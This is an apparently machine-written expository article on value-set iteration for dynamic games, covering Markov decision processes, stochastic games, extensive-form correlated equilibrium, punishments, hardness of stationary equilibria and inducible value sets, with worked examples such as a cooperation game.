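# Value-set iteration: computing the sets of achievable values in dynamic games

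## Background: value iteration, dynamic games and correlated equilibrium

Value-set iteration is a method for solving dynamic games, in which players act repeatedly and their actions affect the circumstances, or state, they face later. For each state, the method keeps a set of payoff vectors, each listing every player's expected payoff from that state onward, and refines these sets until they stop changing. In *Value-Set Iteration*, Gan and Majumdar (2025) use it to find the equilibrium that is best for a coordinator who advises the players. In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) adapt it to a single decision-maker who must respect a cost limit after every possible sequence of events.

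Value-set iteration is based on value iteration, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s for problems with one decision-maker. Value iteration keeps a single number for each state, and it converges because each round brings any two guesses closer together. The set version generally lacks this property, and much of its theory is about how to work without it.

### One decision-maker

A Markov decision process (MDP) models one agent making a sequence of choices. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. It is called "Markov" because the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor with 0 ≤ γ < 1, and the agent aims to maximise the expected sum of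 these discounted rewards. With γ = 2/3, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … = 3. If no reward exceeds R in absolute value, the infinite sum converges and its absolute value is at most R/(1 − γ).

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A history-dependent policy maps the states visited and actions taken so far to a probability distribution over actions. A Markovian policy depends only on the current state and the time, and a stationary policy depends only on the current state.

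Searching directly over policies is difficult. The number of histories grows exponentially with time, so a general history-dependent policy for a long problem is too large to write down. Stationary policies are easy to write down but hard to optimise over. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a five-state example in which the expected total contains products of the probabilities chosen in different states, so the standard tools of convex optimisation do not apply to it directly. Bellman avoided this search by finding the optimal values first and then deriving a policy from them.

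Let v be a list of numbers, one per state, each a guess at what that state is worth. The Bellman operator T turns v into a new list:

(Tv)(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ]

This is the most the agent can get by playing one step from s and then stopping, if it receives v(s′) for ending in s′. Value iteration starts from any v₀ and repeatedly sets vₖ₊₁ = Tvₖ. If v₀ is zero everywhere, vₖ(s) is the best total available from s in k steps.

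Now measure the distance between two guesses by their largest disagreement in any state, ‖u − v‖ = maxₛ |u(s) − v(s)|, which is the sup norm. The operator shrinks this distance by at least the factor γ:

‖Tu − Tv‖ ≤ γ · ‖u − v‖

To prove the claim, let d = ‖u − v‖, so that u(s′) ≤ v(s′) + d for every s′. Fix a state s and an action a. Since the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) sum to 1, the bracket in the formula computed with u is at most the bracket computed with v plus γd. This holds for every action, so it also holds for the maximum over actions, which gives (Tu)(s) ≤ (Tv)(s) + γd. Swapping u and v gives the reverse inequality, and the two together prove the claim. The argument relies on the agent having the same available actions whether the guess is u or v, and would fail if the guess about the future could change which actions are available.

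The operator is also monotone, meaning that if u is at least v in every state, then Tu is at least Tv in every state. This property is useful but not essential for MDPs. The set version relies much more on its counterpart of the property, through a theorem of Alfred Tarski's.

### What a contraction buys

A map that shrinks every distance by at least some fixed factor below 1 is a contraction. Stefan Banach's fixed-point theorem applies to any contraction of a complete metric space into itself, meaning a space with a distance in which every sequence whose terms bunch ever more tightly together has a limit. Lists of real numbers under the sup norm qualify. The theorem supplies a fixed point, here a list v* with Tv* = v*, and there is only one. Repeated application of the map converges to it from any starting point. The speed comes out of the same inequality:

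‖v* − vₖ‖ ≤ γ^k · ‖v* − v₀‖

T has at most one fixed point, because two fixed points at distance d would have to satisfy d ≤ γd, which forces d = 0. The distance between successive iterates is at most γ times the previous distance, so the iterates form a Cauchy sequence and converge to a fixed point. Since v* = Tv*, each round multiplies the distance between v* and the current iterate by at most γ, which gives the bound above after k rounds.

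The bound involves the unknown v*, but a small rearrangement produces a test that anyone can run. The distance from vₖ to v* is at most the distance from vₖ to Tvₖ plus the distance from Tvₖ to Tv*, and that last piece is at most γ‖v* − vₖ‖. Therefore

‖v* − vₖ‖ ≤ ‖Tvₖ − vₖ‖ / (1 − γ)

and the agent can stop with an error of at most ε as soon as one more round would change no entry by more than ε(1 − γ).

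The smallest possible example has one state and one action with reward 1. With γ = 2/3 the operator is Tv = 1 + (2/3)v and its fixed point is 3. From a start at 0 the iterates run 0, 1, 5/3, 19/9 and so on upward. From a start at 9 they run 9, 7, 17/3, 43/9 and so on downward. Either way each error is exactly two thirds of the one before. Getting from 0 to within 0.01 of the answer takes 15 rounds. Grand-Clément gives a general upper limit on the number of rounds before the stopping test succeeds,

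⌊ (1/(1 − γ)) · ln( ‖v₁ − v₀‖ / (ε(1 − γ)) ) ⌋ + 1

which comes to 18 here. At γ = 0.99 the same formula gives 922. Patience is expensive, but the price is known in advance.

Choosing an action in each state that attains the maximum in the Bellman formula at v* defines a stationary policy whose expected total from each state s is exactly v*(s). No policy does better, even one that uses the full history. After any history that ends in s, one more step followed by a payoff of v*(s′) is worth at most (Tv*)(s) = v*(s). By induction, the expected rewards from H steps plus a final payoff discounted by γ^H come to at most v*(s). The payoff term vanishes as H grows, so the expected total reward is also at most v*(s). If iteration stops at a vₖ within ε of v*, choosing the best action according to vₖ loses at most 2εγ/(1 − γ), or 4ε when γ = 2/3.

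So in an MDP memory is worthless, and one number per state holds all that the agent needs to know about the future.

### Several players

*Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) extended this framework to more than one player. *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes Shapley's model as the first general dynamic model of a game. In a stochastic game, also known as a Markov game, all players choose actions at the same time in the current state s. The joint action **a** = (a₁, …, aₙ) then determines a reward rᵢ(s, **a**) for each player i and the probabilities p(s′ | s, **a**) of the next state. Each player tries to maximize their own expected discounted total reward. A stochastic game with one player is an MDP, and a stochastic game with one state is a repeated game, in which the players play the same one-shot game over and over.

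Shapley studied two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's reward is always the negative of the other's. In a single round with payoff table u for player 1, the value val[u] is the largest expected payoff that player 1 can guarantee by some randomised choice, whatever player 2 does. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, player 2 can hold player 1's expected payoff to at most val[u]. A zero-sum table may have several Nash equilibria (choices, one per player, from which neither player gains by deviating alone), but they all give player 1 the same expected payoff.

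Shapley's iteration is Bellman's with val in place of the maximum:

(Tv)(s) = val[ r₁(s, ·) + γ · Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, ·) · v(s′) ]

To paraphrase Sorin's *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, the players play once, and each adds an evaluation of the new state to the payoff. The operator is still a contraction because val is non-expansive, a term used in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2021): if two tables differ by at most d in every entry, their values differ by at most d. This holds because a randomised choice that guarantees player 1 some amount x in the first table guarantees at least x − d in the second. For example, matching pennies, where player 1 wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they differ, has value 0, and raising one of the winning entries to 1.1 raises the value only to about 0.024. In Shapley's formula the tables for two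 guesses u and v differ by at most γ‖u − v‖, so the operator is a contraction with factor γ and Banach's theorem applies. The fixed point lists the equilibrium value of every state, and stationary strategies achieve it.

Most games are general-sum, meaning that the players' interests partly conflict and partly agree. The iteration has no direct counterpart for these games because, as Ozdaglar and colleagues point out, their value is not uniquely defined. Suppose two people want to meet but prefer different places. They get 2 and 1 if they meet at one place, 1 and 2 if they meet at the other, and nothing if they miss each other. Meeting at either place is an equilibrium. An operator that must return one payoff per player would need a rule for choosing between these equilibria, and the game does not provide one.

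Even a well-chosen selection rule would not restore the contraction. Suppose player 2 alone chooses between left and right. Player 1 gets 0 from left and 10 from right, while player 2 gets 0.001 from left and 0 from right. The only equilibrium is left, so player 1 gets 0. If player 2 instead gets 0 from left and 0.001 from right, the only equilibrium is right, and player 1 gets 10. Player 1's equilibrium payoff changes by 10 even though no entry in the payoff table changes by more than 0.001. No selection rule could prevent this, because each table has only one equilibrium.

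Fink and Takahashi proved separately in 1964 that every discounted stochastic game with finitely many players, states and actions has an equilibrium in stationary strategies. The difficulty is finding such an equilibrium and determining whether another, perhaps one that uses memory, would be better for the players.

### Recommendations and correlated equilibrium

The equilibria in this subject involve a coordinator, an idea Robert Aumann introduced for one-shot games in the 1970s. For example, two drivers meet at a crossing, and each can yield or push. They get 6 each if both yield and 0 each if both push. If only one pushes, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. A coordinator draws one of three outcomes with equal probability (both yield, or either one pushes alone) and tells each driver only their own part. A driver told to push knows that the other will yield, so pushing gives 7 and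 yielding gives 6. A driver told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or push, so yielding is worth 4 on average and pushing 3.5. The driver therefore obeys in both cases.

Each driver's expected payoff is 5, for a total of 10. In the game's three Nash equilibria, the expected totals are 9, 9 and 9⅓. The draw must stay private because if both drivers learned that it was "both yield", each would push.

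Gan and Majumdar extend this to stochastic games with n agents and a principal, the coordinator whose payoff is to be maximized. At each step the principal draws a joint action and privately recommends to each agent its part. All players then act at once, and the agents are free to disobey. All players see the actions and the next state, and remember the whole history. The principal may have its own action and reward. If it has no action, the rewards and transitions depend only on the state and the agents' actions.

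In general, the principal's policy maps a history and a current state to a probability distribution over joint recommendations. The history records the state, the principal's recommendations and the players' actions at each past step, so the policy can treat an agent who disobeyed differently from one who obeyed. A stationary policy ignores the history and uses one fixed distribution for each state. From any history onward, a policy gives each player, including the principal, an expected discounted total reward. The list of these totals is a value vector.

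A policy is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by disobeying after any history. To state this exactly, let σ be the past history, s the current state and b the action that agent i has just heard. Write Qᵢ(σ; s, **a**) for the agent's expected total from this step on if the principal has drawn **a** and everyone obeys from now on. Write Qᵢ^ρ(σ; s, **a**) for the same total if agent i instead follows a deviation plan ρ, which may prescribe disobedience now, later or repeatedly. The incentive constraint is

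Σ π(**a** | σ, s) · Qᵢ(σ; s, **a**) ≥ Σ π(**a** | σ, s) · Qᵢ^ρ(σ; s, **a**)

where π is the policy and both sums run over the joint actions whose i-th part is b. The agent does not know which of these the principal drew, so the constraint compares averages over them, just as the driver who heard "yield" had to do. It must hold for every agent, history, state, recommendation and deviation plan.

Notions of correlated equilibrium also differ in when players receive recommendations. In the older, normal-form notion, the coordinator gives each player a complete plan at the start and sends nothing more. Gan and Majumdar use the extensive-form notion, which von Stengel and Forges (2008) defined in *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium*. In it, a player learns the recommendation for a decision only on reaching that decision. From here on, "correlated equilibrium" means the extensive-form notion.

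An example from Solan (2000), in *Rationality and Extensive Form Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, brings out the difference. Player 1 picks a row and player 2 a column:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **B** | go to stage 2 | 0, 0 | 1, −4 |

If play reaches stage 2, player 2 alone chooses between payoffs of (3, −1) and (0, −2). When all signals come at the start, the only correlated equilibrium payoff is (1, 0). Both players can do better if a device recommends (T, L) with probability 0.6 and (B, L) with probability 0.4, and tells player 2 only at stage 2 which row it recommended. Player 2 then punishes with (0, −2) if player 1 played B against the recommendation, and otherwise chooses (3, −1). Player 1 obeys because playing B against the recommendation yields 0, while T yields 1. Player 2 obeys because, without knowing the recommended row, they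 expect 0.2 from L, 0 from C and −0.4 from R. The expected payoffs are (1.8, 0.2).

Player 2 needs the signal at stage 2 to learn the row and so know whom to punish. If player 2 already knew the row during stage 1, L would no longer be the best reply, because R is better against T and C is better against B.

Solan's notion is more permissive than Gan and Majumdar's in one respect. Carrying out the punishment at stage 2 lowers player 2's payoff by an extra 1, so player 2 would rather not do it. Solan allows such threats because nobody has to act on them in equilibrium. Gan and Majumdar impose the incentive constraint after every history, including those that only disobedience can produce, so agents must be willing to carry out every punishment. This arrangement therefore fails their definition.

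### The cooperation game

A small game, modelled on one of Gan and Majumdar's, will serve for calculation. Two players run a profitable partnership. At each step each of them cooperates or defects, and the partnership lasts only while both cooperate:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 1, 1; play continues | −1, g; play ends |
| **Player 1 defects** | g, −1; play ends | 0, 0; play ends |

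After play ends, no one receives any further payoff. The discount factor is γ = 2/3, and g, the one-off gain from betraying a cooperating partner, is 2 unless stated otherwise. The principal only advises the players, and its own payoff could be, for instance, the sum of theirs.

The principal may use only pure recommendations, with no lotteries, so that the values can be calculated by hand. The players could then obey only two recommendations, that both cooperate or that both defect. If the principal advised one player to cooperate and the other to defect, the player told to cooperate would get −1 by obeying and 0 by defecting, and play would end in either case. Both players therefore always have the same value, and a single number x can stand for the value vector (x, x).

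The restriction rules out some schemes that both players would obey. For example, a principal could toss a coin at the start and recommend permanent cooperation on heads and immediate defection on tails, which would give each player 3/2 in expectation. The general theory allows such lotteries, and only the worked examples exclude them.

Two equilibria are easy to check. If the principal always recommends defection, a player who cooperates instead gets −1 rather than 0, so both obey and the value is 0. If the principal recommends cooperation until the game ends, each player's value is 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … = 3. A player who defects gets 2 and ends the game, which is worse than 3, so both obey. Permanent cooperation is an equilibrium whenever g is at most 3. Both policies are stationary, and they give the same state different values.

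The game also shows that intuitions from MDPs carry over poorly. In an MDP, cutting the problem off after k steps changes the value of a state by at most γ^k · R/(1 − γ), so a long finite problem approximates an infinite one well. If the cooperation game is cut off after k steps, the players never cooperate. In the last step, defecting gives a higher reward whatever the partner does (2 against 1, or 0 against −1), so both defect. In the step before that, the future value is therefore 0 whatever the players do, so the same comparison applies, and so on back to the first step. As Gan and Majumdar observe of their version, this happens however large k is, so the value is 0 in every truncated game and 3 is achievable only when there is no last step.

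## Why one value per state is not enough

In the cooperation game, the principal needs no memory because a defection ends play and leaves nobody to punish. Suppose instead that play always returns to the same single state, whatever the players do, with the same payoffs and discount factor of 2/3. Under a stationary policy, the principal draws tomorrow's recommendations from the same distribution whatever happens today, so a player who defects loses nothing later. Defecting also gives a higher payoff today, whatever the partner does. The only stationary correlated equilibrium is therefore permanent defection, worth 0 to each player.

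A principal with memory can do much better. It recommends cooperation until someone disobeys, and defection forever after that. Obeying is worth 3, while disobeying is worth 2 now and 0 later, so both players obey. They would also carry out the punishment, since permanent defection is itself an equilibrium. The threat of getting 0 sustains cooperation. The same state is worth 3 to each player if no one has disobeyed and 0 if someone has, so a single value per player cannot describe it.

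### A cost limit after every history

Memory can also matter when there is only one decision-maker and nobody to punish. In a standard constrained MDP, each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent must keep its expected discounted cost from the initial state below a limit. Stationary policies suffice for this problem, and efficient methods find the best one. But a limit that applies only at the start allows low costs in early steps to offset very high expected costs later.

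Gan and Mandal close this gap by applying a limit again after every history that the policy can reach. Their model, the subprocess-constrained MDP, adds to an ordinary MDP a cost c(s, a) for each state and action and a threshold θ(s) for each state. For every reachable history h that ends in a state sₜ, the policy must satisfy

E[ Σₖ γ^k · c(sₜ₊ₖ, aₜ₊ₖ) | h ] ≤ θ(sₜ)

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. One of their motivating cases is a robot that enters a narrow passage near people. The risk of a collision from that point on should be acceptable, however safe the whole trip looked at the outset.

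Their smallest example has three states and a terminal state. The process starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, moves to s₃ in either case, and ends after one action there. At s₃, action a has no reward and no cost, while action b has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The thresholds are 0 at s₁ and 1 at s₂ and s₃.

Suppose a stationary policy chooses b at s₃ with probability q. The expected discounted cost from s₁ is γq, and the threshold there is 0, so q must be 0. The policy uses the same q after starting in s₂, even though the threshold there permits b. Every feasible stationary policy therefore earns 0. An agent that remembers where it started can choose a after s₁ and b after s₂, which satisfies every threshold and earns γ/2, or 1/3 when γ = 2/3.

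A time-varying policy does no better than a stationary one here, because the agent reaches s₃ at the second step on both paths. A small tolerance hardly helps either. If the agent may exceed each threshold by δ, a stationary policy can raise q to δ/γ, but then earns only δ.

### Why a long finite game is a poor substitute

The cooperation game showed that a cutoff can destroy an equilibrium. Backward induction from any last step leaves only defection, worth 0, while endless cooperation is worth 3. Lotteries do not change this, because no draw by the principal gives a player a reason to cooperate in the last step.

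The result looks odd because the payoffs that the cutoff removes, those after 20 steps of cooperation, are worth only about 0.0009 to a player at the start. But to a player who has reached the last step, they are worth 3 discounted once, or 2, which makes cooperation worthwhile.

Gan and Majumdar propose to repair the finite game by adding an estimate of the payoffs that would have followed the last step. Suppose that if both players cooperate in the last step, each receives a final payoff w one step later. Cooperation in the last step requires 1 + (2/3)w ≥ 2, so w must be at least 3/2. With w = 3, the players can cooperate throughout, and the game is worth exactly 3 at every step. With w = 1, they defect throughout. With w = 9, they can cooperate, but the last step appears to be worth 7, which no equilibrium of the infinite game achieves. Gan and Majumdar compare such overestimates to bubbles.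 The repair works only with the right estimate, and finding it is most of the original problem.

Truncation does work for the easier task of finding one equilibrium. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, note that backward induction efficiently computes approximate correlated equilibria of discounted games if the policy may vary with time. In the cooperation game, backward induction finds permanent defection. This is an equilibrium of the infinite game, but the worst one, because each player can guarantee itself at least 0 by defecting.

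### When state-action values do not identify the equilibrium

One response to these difficulties is to give up some value and look only for a stationary equilibrium, which always exists. Many algorithms adapt value iteration and are designed to find one. They compute state-action values, often called Q-values, which give player i's expected total if the players take a given joint action now and follow the policy afterwards. They then derive the policy from the table of these values.

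Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, showed that this last step can be impossible. Their example has two states and a discount factor of 3/4. Player 1 alone acts in state 1, and player 2 alone acts in state 2. Whoever acts can keep play in the current state or send it to the other:

| | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1, player 1 keeps** | 1 | 0 |
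| **State 1, player 1 sends** | 0 | 3 |
| **State 2, player 2 keeps** | 3 | 1 |
| **State 2, player 2 sends** | 0 | 0 |

No stationary equilibrium exists without randomisation, because player 2 prefers to match player 1's action, while player 1 prefers to do the opposite of player 2. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 sends with probability 5/12. Each player is then indifferent in their own state, where sending and keeping are both worth 4.

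*Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games* (Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich, 2005) extends the example to an infinite family of games. In one of these games, player 1's reward is 1 higher than in the original both when player 1 sends and when player 2 keeps. Player 2's equilibrium probability of sending rises from 5/12 to 3/4, and the value of state 2 to player 1 falls from 16/3 to 4, but the state-action values do not change. For example, sending from state 1 is worth 0 + (3/4)(16/3) = 4 to player 1 in the original game and 1 + (3/4)·4 = 4 in the new one. An algorithm that has only the table of state-action values therefore cannot determine whether player 2 should send with probability 5/12 or 3/4.

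This result covers only stationary equilibria and methods that use state-action values alone. Zinkevich and colleagues acknowledge that storing state values as well might avoid the problem, and in this family it does. If player 2 sends with probability q, state 2 is worth 7 − 4q to player 1, so q can be calculated from the state's value.

Zinkevich and colleagues also proved that value iteration started from zero never converges to the equilibrium values of the original game, whichever one-round equilibrium it selects at each step. If the player in control always takes the better action, both players keep in round 1. Player 1 switches to sending in round 2, and player 2 does the same in round 3. Player 1 goes back to keeping in round 4, and by round 5 both keep again.

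Such cycles can form an equilibrium, in which the players rotate through a fixed list of stationary policies. In 26% of random games with ten states and three actions per player, none of the methods that Zinkevich and colleagues tried found a stationary equilibrium. One of the methods found a cyclic equilibrium in about 99% of their random games. But a cyclic equilibrium again gives one state several values. In another two-state game, Greenwald and colleagues describe a cycle of four policies in which player A's own state is worth 1 to A in two phases and 4/3 in the other two.

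### The difficulty of finding any stationary equilibrium

Another algorithm might find stationary equilibria, but there is strong evidence that none can do so quickly in general. Linear programming efficiently finds a correlated equilibrium of a one-shot game, but Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a stationary one in a stochastic game is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, although the proof that a solution exists gives no fast way to find it. The hardest problems in the class include computing a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game, and none of them has a known polynomial-time algorithm.

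The result holds for two players, a discount factor of 1/2 and some constant error. It also covers coarse correlated equilibria, in which a player need only prefer following the recommendations to ignoring them altogether. Every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse one, so finding a correlated equilibrium is at least as hard. In the proof, each state has a single controlling player with two actions, and the probability of one action encodes a number between 0 and 1. The rewards and transitions force these numbers to satisfy the gates of a circuit, and finding such numbers is PPAD-hard.

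This version requires that no player can gain much from any state. For the version where the requirement applies only on average over the starting states, Daskalakis and colleagues proved hardness when the error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of states. To show hardness for a constant error, they relied on the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture, which is roughly that satisfying all but a small fraction of a circuit's gates is also PPAD-hard. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since announced a proof of this conjecture, but the paper still treats the conjecture as a hypothesis.

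Because only one player acts at a time in these games, a coarse correlated equilibrium amounts to a Nash equilibrium, and this equivalence might have explained the hardness. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) ruled that out in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* by proving that the problem remains PPAD-hard when both players affect the rewards but one player controls every transition, a setting where the equivalence does not hold in general.

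### The difficulty of finding a good stationary policy

Gan and Majumdar, like Gan and Mandal, study a different task, getting close to the best stationary policy. Both pairs prove that, for some constants ε and δ, it is NP-hard to find a stationary policy that falls short of the best by at most ε and violates each constraint by at most δ. Both reductions start from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause of a formula. Each clause contains three literals (variables or their negations), at least one of which must be true. The proofs use a version in which either some assignment satisfies every clause or none satisfies more than a fraction β of them. Telling these cases apart is NP-hard for any constant β between 7/8 and 1.

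Gan and Mandal turn the formula into a subprocess-constrained MDP in which every reward equals the corresponding cost:

1. From the start, the process moves to a clause chosen uniformly at random.
2. The agent picks one of the clause's three literals, or quits and gets nothing.
3. A positive literal pays γ at once, and a negated literal pays 0. Either way, the process moves on to the variable in that literal.
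4. At the variable, the agent takes an action that pays 0, which stands for "true", or an action that pays 1, which stands for "false". The process then ends.

The threshold is γ at every positive literal and too high to have any effect elsewhere. Suppose the agent chooses "false" at some variable with probability q. A path through the variable's positive literal has cost γ + γq from that literal on, so it is permitted only if q = 0. A path through its negated literal has reward γq, which equals γ only if q = 1. A stationary policy has a single q for each variable, so either the positive or the negated literals of that variable can give the full reward, but not both.

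If some assignment satisfies the formula, the agent can follow it and earn γ from a true literal in every clause. That is worth γ³ from the start, after two more steps of discounting. Now suppose that no assignment satisfies more than a fraction β of the clauses, and allow violations of up to δ = γη, for some η below 1 − β. A positive literal is then usable only if q ≤ η. Call a variable true if its q is at most η, and false otherwise. The clauses that this assignment satisfies earn at most (1 + η)γ² each, and the others at most ηγ². The total from the start is therefore at most

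γ³ · [ β(1 + η) + (1 − β)η ] = (β + η)γ³

which is less than γ³. An algorithm that came close enough to the best stationary policy would reveal which kind of formula it had been given. With β = 0.9, η = 0.05 and γ = 2/3, "close enough" means an ε of about 0.007 and a δ of about 0.033. The theorem therefore leaves open whether rougher approximations are easy.

An agent with memory can solve this family of problems trivially. It chooses "true" after a positive literal and "false" after a negated one, even when both lead to the same variable. Every clause then gives its full reward, so the agent gets γ³ whether or not the formula is satisfiable. The problems are hard only when the agent must treat a variable the same way on every visit.

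Gan and Majumdar's reduction uses incentives instead of cost limits. At each clause, agent 1 can move play to a variable that appears positively, agent 2 can move it to one that appears negated, and both can take an outside payoff instead. At the variable, the principal chooses which agent to favour at the other's expense. A stationary principal can therefore attract only one of the two agents to each variable, just as an assignment makes the variable either true or false. The result holds for every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, with two agents, at most four actions per player and a horizon of three steps. It also covers policies that vary with time, because play can reach each state at only one time step.

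### The inducible value set

History-dependent policies avoid these obstacles, but there are far too many histories to list. If a principal and two agents each have four actions, every step has 64 possible joint recommendations and 64 joint actions. After ten steps, there are about 10³⁶ histories, even before counting the states. Gan and Majumdar work with the values that policies produce instead of listing histories.

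A value vector is inducible at state s if some correlated equilibrium delivers it from s. The inducible value set collects all such vectors:

V*(s) = { V^π(s) : π is a correlated equilibrium }

Here V^π(s) is the value vector that π gives when play starts in s. With n agents and a principal, V*(s) is a set of points in (n + 1)-dimensional space. The principal's best equilibrium achieves the point in V*(s_init) with the largest entry for the principal, where s_init is the initial state.

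If we leave out the principal's own payoff, V* contains only (0, 0) and (3, 3) in the cooperation game with pure recommendations. The principal cannot plan to recommend cooperation for a while and defection later, because in the last cooperative step each player would prefer a payoff of 2 from defecting to a payoff of 1 from cooperating. If the principal may toss a coin at the start, V* also contains every point on the line between (0, 0) and (3, 3).

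For a subprocess-constrained MDP, the corresponding set contains the pairs of expected reward and cost that feasible policies achieve. In Gan and Mandal's three-state example, the achievable pairs at s₃ are all (x, x) with x between 0 and 1, while the only achievable pair at s₁ is (0, 0).

The principal can use a value from these sets in place of the whole history. Suppose the principal is following a correlated equilibrium, and after some history play is in state s with onward value v. The incentive constraints hold after every history, so the rest of the policy is itself a correlated equilibrium from s, and v belongs to V*(s). Suppose the principal then replaces the rest of the policy with any other correlated equilibrium that delivers v from s. At every earlier step, this part of the future affects the players' expected totals only through v, so their incentives to obey are unchanged.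 From s onward, they have no reason to disobey because the new policy is also a correlated equilibrium.

The principal therefore needs to remember only the current state and the value it has promised, not the rest of the history. In the three-state example, the agent carries the promise (0, 0) from s₁ to s₃, or (1, 1) from s₂, and the promise alone determines its action. In the partnership that never ends, the promise is 3 for each player until someone disobeys and 0 afterwards. The principal can keep any promise in V*(s) by splitting it into a recommendation for the current step and new promises for the next state, each of which must be in that state's inducible value set.

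## The update rule for sets of values

Splitting a promise into a recommendation and new promises is also the basic step of value-set iteration. The update map Φ takes an assignment V of value sets to states and returns a new assignment. The new set for state s, Φ(V)(s), contains every value vector that the principal could deliver from s if it could keep any promise in V from the next step on. Φ uses all the promises in V, even those that the principal cannot keep in any equilibrium.

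### Three conditions

To deliver a value vector v from s, the principal chooses a probability distribution μ over joint recommendations for the current step. It also chooses an onward value w(**a**, **c**, s′) for each joint recommendation **a**, joint action **c** that the players take, and next state s′. Gan and Majumdar require μ and w to satisfy three conditions.

The Bellman equation splits v into today's payoff and the onward values:

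v = Σ μ(**a**) · [ r(s, **a**) + γ · Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, **a**) · w(**a**, **a**, s′) ]

The outer sum runs over all joint actions, and r(s, **a**) lists every player's reward. The onward value has **a** in both places because the equation assumes every player obeys.

The incentive constraint makes sure that they do. Suppose agent i hears b and considers playing d instead. Let **a**′ be the joint action **a** with agent i's part changed from b to d. Then, for every agent i and all actions b and d,

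Σ μ(**a**) · [ rᵢ(s, **a**) + γ · Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, **a**) · wᵢ(**a**, **a**, s′) ] ≥ Σ μ(**a**) · [ rᵢ(s, **a**′) + γ · Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, **a**′) · wᵢ(**a**, **a**′, s′) ]

where the outer sums run over the joint actions whose i-th part is b. The left side is what the agent expects from obeying. The right side is what it expects from disobeying now and obeying from the next step on.

Finally, the principal may promise only what V contains:

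w(**a**, **c**, s′) ∈ V(s′) for all **a**, **c** and s′

Φ(V)(s) is the set of all v for which some μ and w meet these conditions. If the sets in V are convex polytopes, a linear program can test whether a given v belongs to Φ(V)(s).

The Bellman operator is a special case of Φ. With a principal and no agents, the incentive constraint disappears, and the largest number in Φ(V)(s) is what the Bellman operator returns when applied to the largest number in each V(s′). Value iteration can therefore ignore the rest of each set, but when there are agents, the lower values matter too.

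### Punishments

The Bellman equation uses onward values only for steps in which everyone obeyed. The values w(**a**, **a**′, s′), which follow a deviation by agent i, appear only on the right side of the incentive constraint. Play never reaches them if everyone obeys, but they determine what an agent would get by disobeying and so serve as the punishments that keep agents obedient.

Take the partnership that never ends, with g = 2 and γ = 2/3. Suppose that the principal recommends cooperation and promises each player w if both obey, and x to a player who defects. Obeying is worth 1 + (2/3)w and defecting is worth 2 + (2/3)x, so the players cooperate only if

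w − x ≥ 3/2

If V contains only the value 3, w and x are both 3 and cooperation fails. If V also contains 0, the principal can set x = 0, and both players cooperate. An algorithm that kept only the best values would therefore lose them at the next update, because it would have discarded the threats that support them.

The principal can choose a different punishment for each player. Prokopovych and Smith (2004), in *Subgame Perfect Correlated Equilibria in Repeated Games*, give an example in which two players play the following game twice, with a discount factor of 1/2:

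| | Player 2 plays 1 | Player 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays 1** | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| **Player 1 plays 2** | 10, 2 | 0, 0 |

The principal first recommends action 1 to both players. If they obey, it picks one of the three outcomes with positive payoffs for the second round, each with equal probability, which makes that round worth 20/3 to each player. If player 1 disobeyed, the principal instead recommends (2, 10), and if player 2 disobeyed, it recommends (10, 2). Obeying is worth 8 + 10/3 = 11⅓, and disobeying is worth 10 + 1 = 11. Both players accept the punishment, since the one who disobeyed would get 0 instead of 2 by resisting, and the other gets 10.

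A harsher punishment only makes the incentive constraint easier to satisfy. If agent i alone disobeys, the principal can detect this by comparing **a** with **c**, and it loses nothing by always choosing the vector in V(s′) that is worst for agent i, provided that a worst one exists. The onward values after two or more agents deviate appear in neither formula, so they can be any member of V(s′). But if V(s′) is empty for even one state, no w satisfies the third condition, and Φ(V) is empty at every state.

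The third condition also keeps the threats credible. It rules out player 2's threat in Solan's example, because (0, −2) is not an inducible value at stage 2.

### The map in the cooperation game

In the cooperation game, let V be the set of values for the state in which the partnership is still running. As before, the players could obey only two pure recommendations:

- Joint defection is worth 0 and needs no promise, so 0 is in Φ(V) whatever V contains.
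- Joint cooperation with a promise of w is worth 1 + (2/3)w, while defecting gives 2. The players therefore obey if w ≥ 3/2, the same threshold as for the final payoff in the finite game.

Therefore

Φ(V) = {0} ∪ { 1 + 2w/3 : w in V, w ≥ 3/2 }

For other values of g, the threshold is (3/2)(g − 1). At g = 3 it reaches 3, the value of permanent cooperation, which is why cooperation is impossible for any larger g. Some examples with g = 2 are:

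| V | Promises that support cooperation | Φ(V) |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | none | {0} |
| {2} | 2 | {0, 7/3} |
| {9} | 9 | {0, 7} |
| {0, 3} | 3 | {0, 3} |
| all numbers from 0 to 9 | 3/2 to 9 | 0 and all numbers from 2 to 7 |

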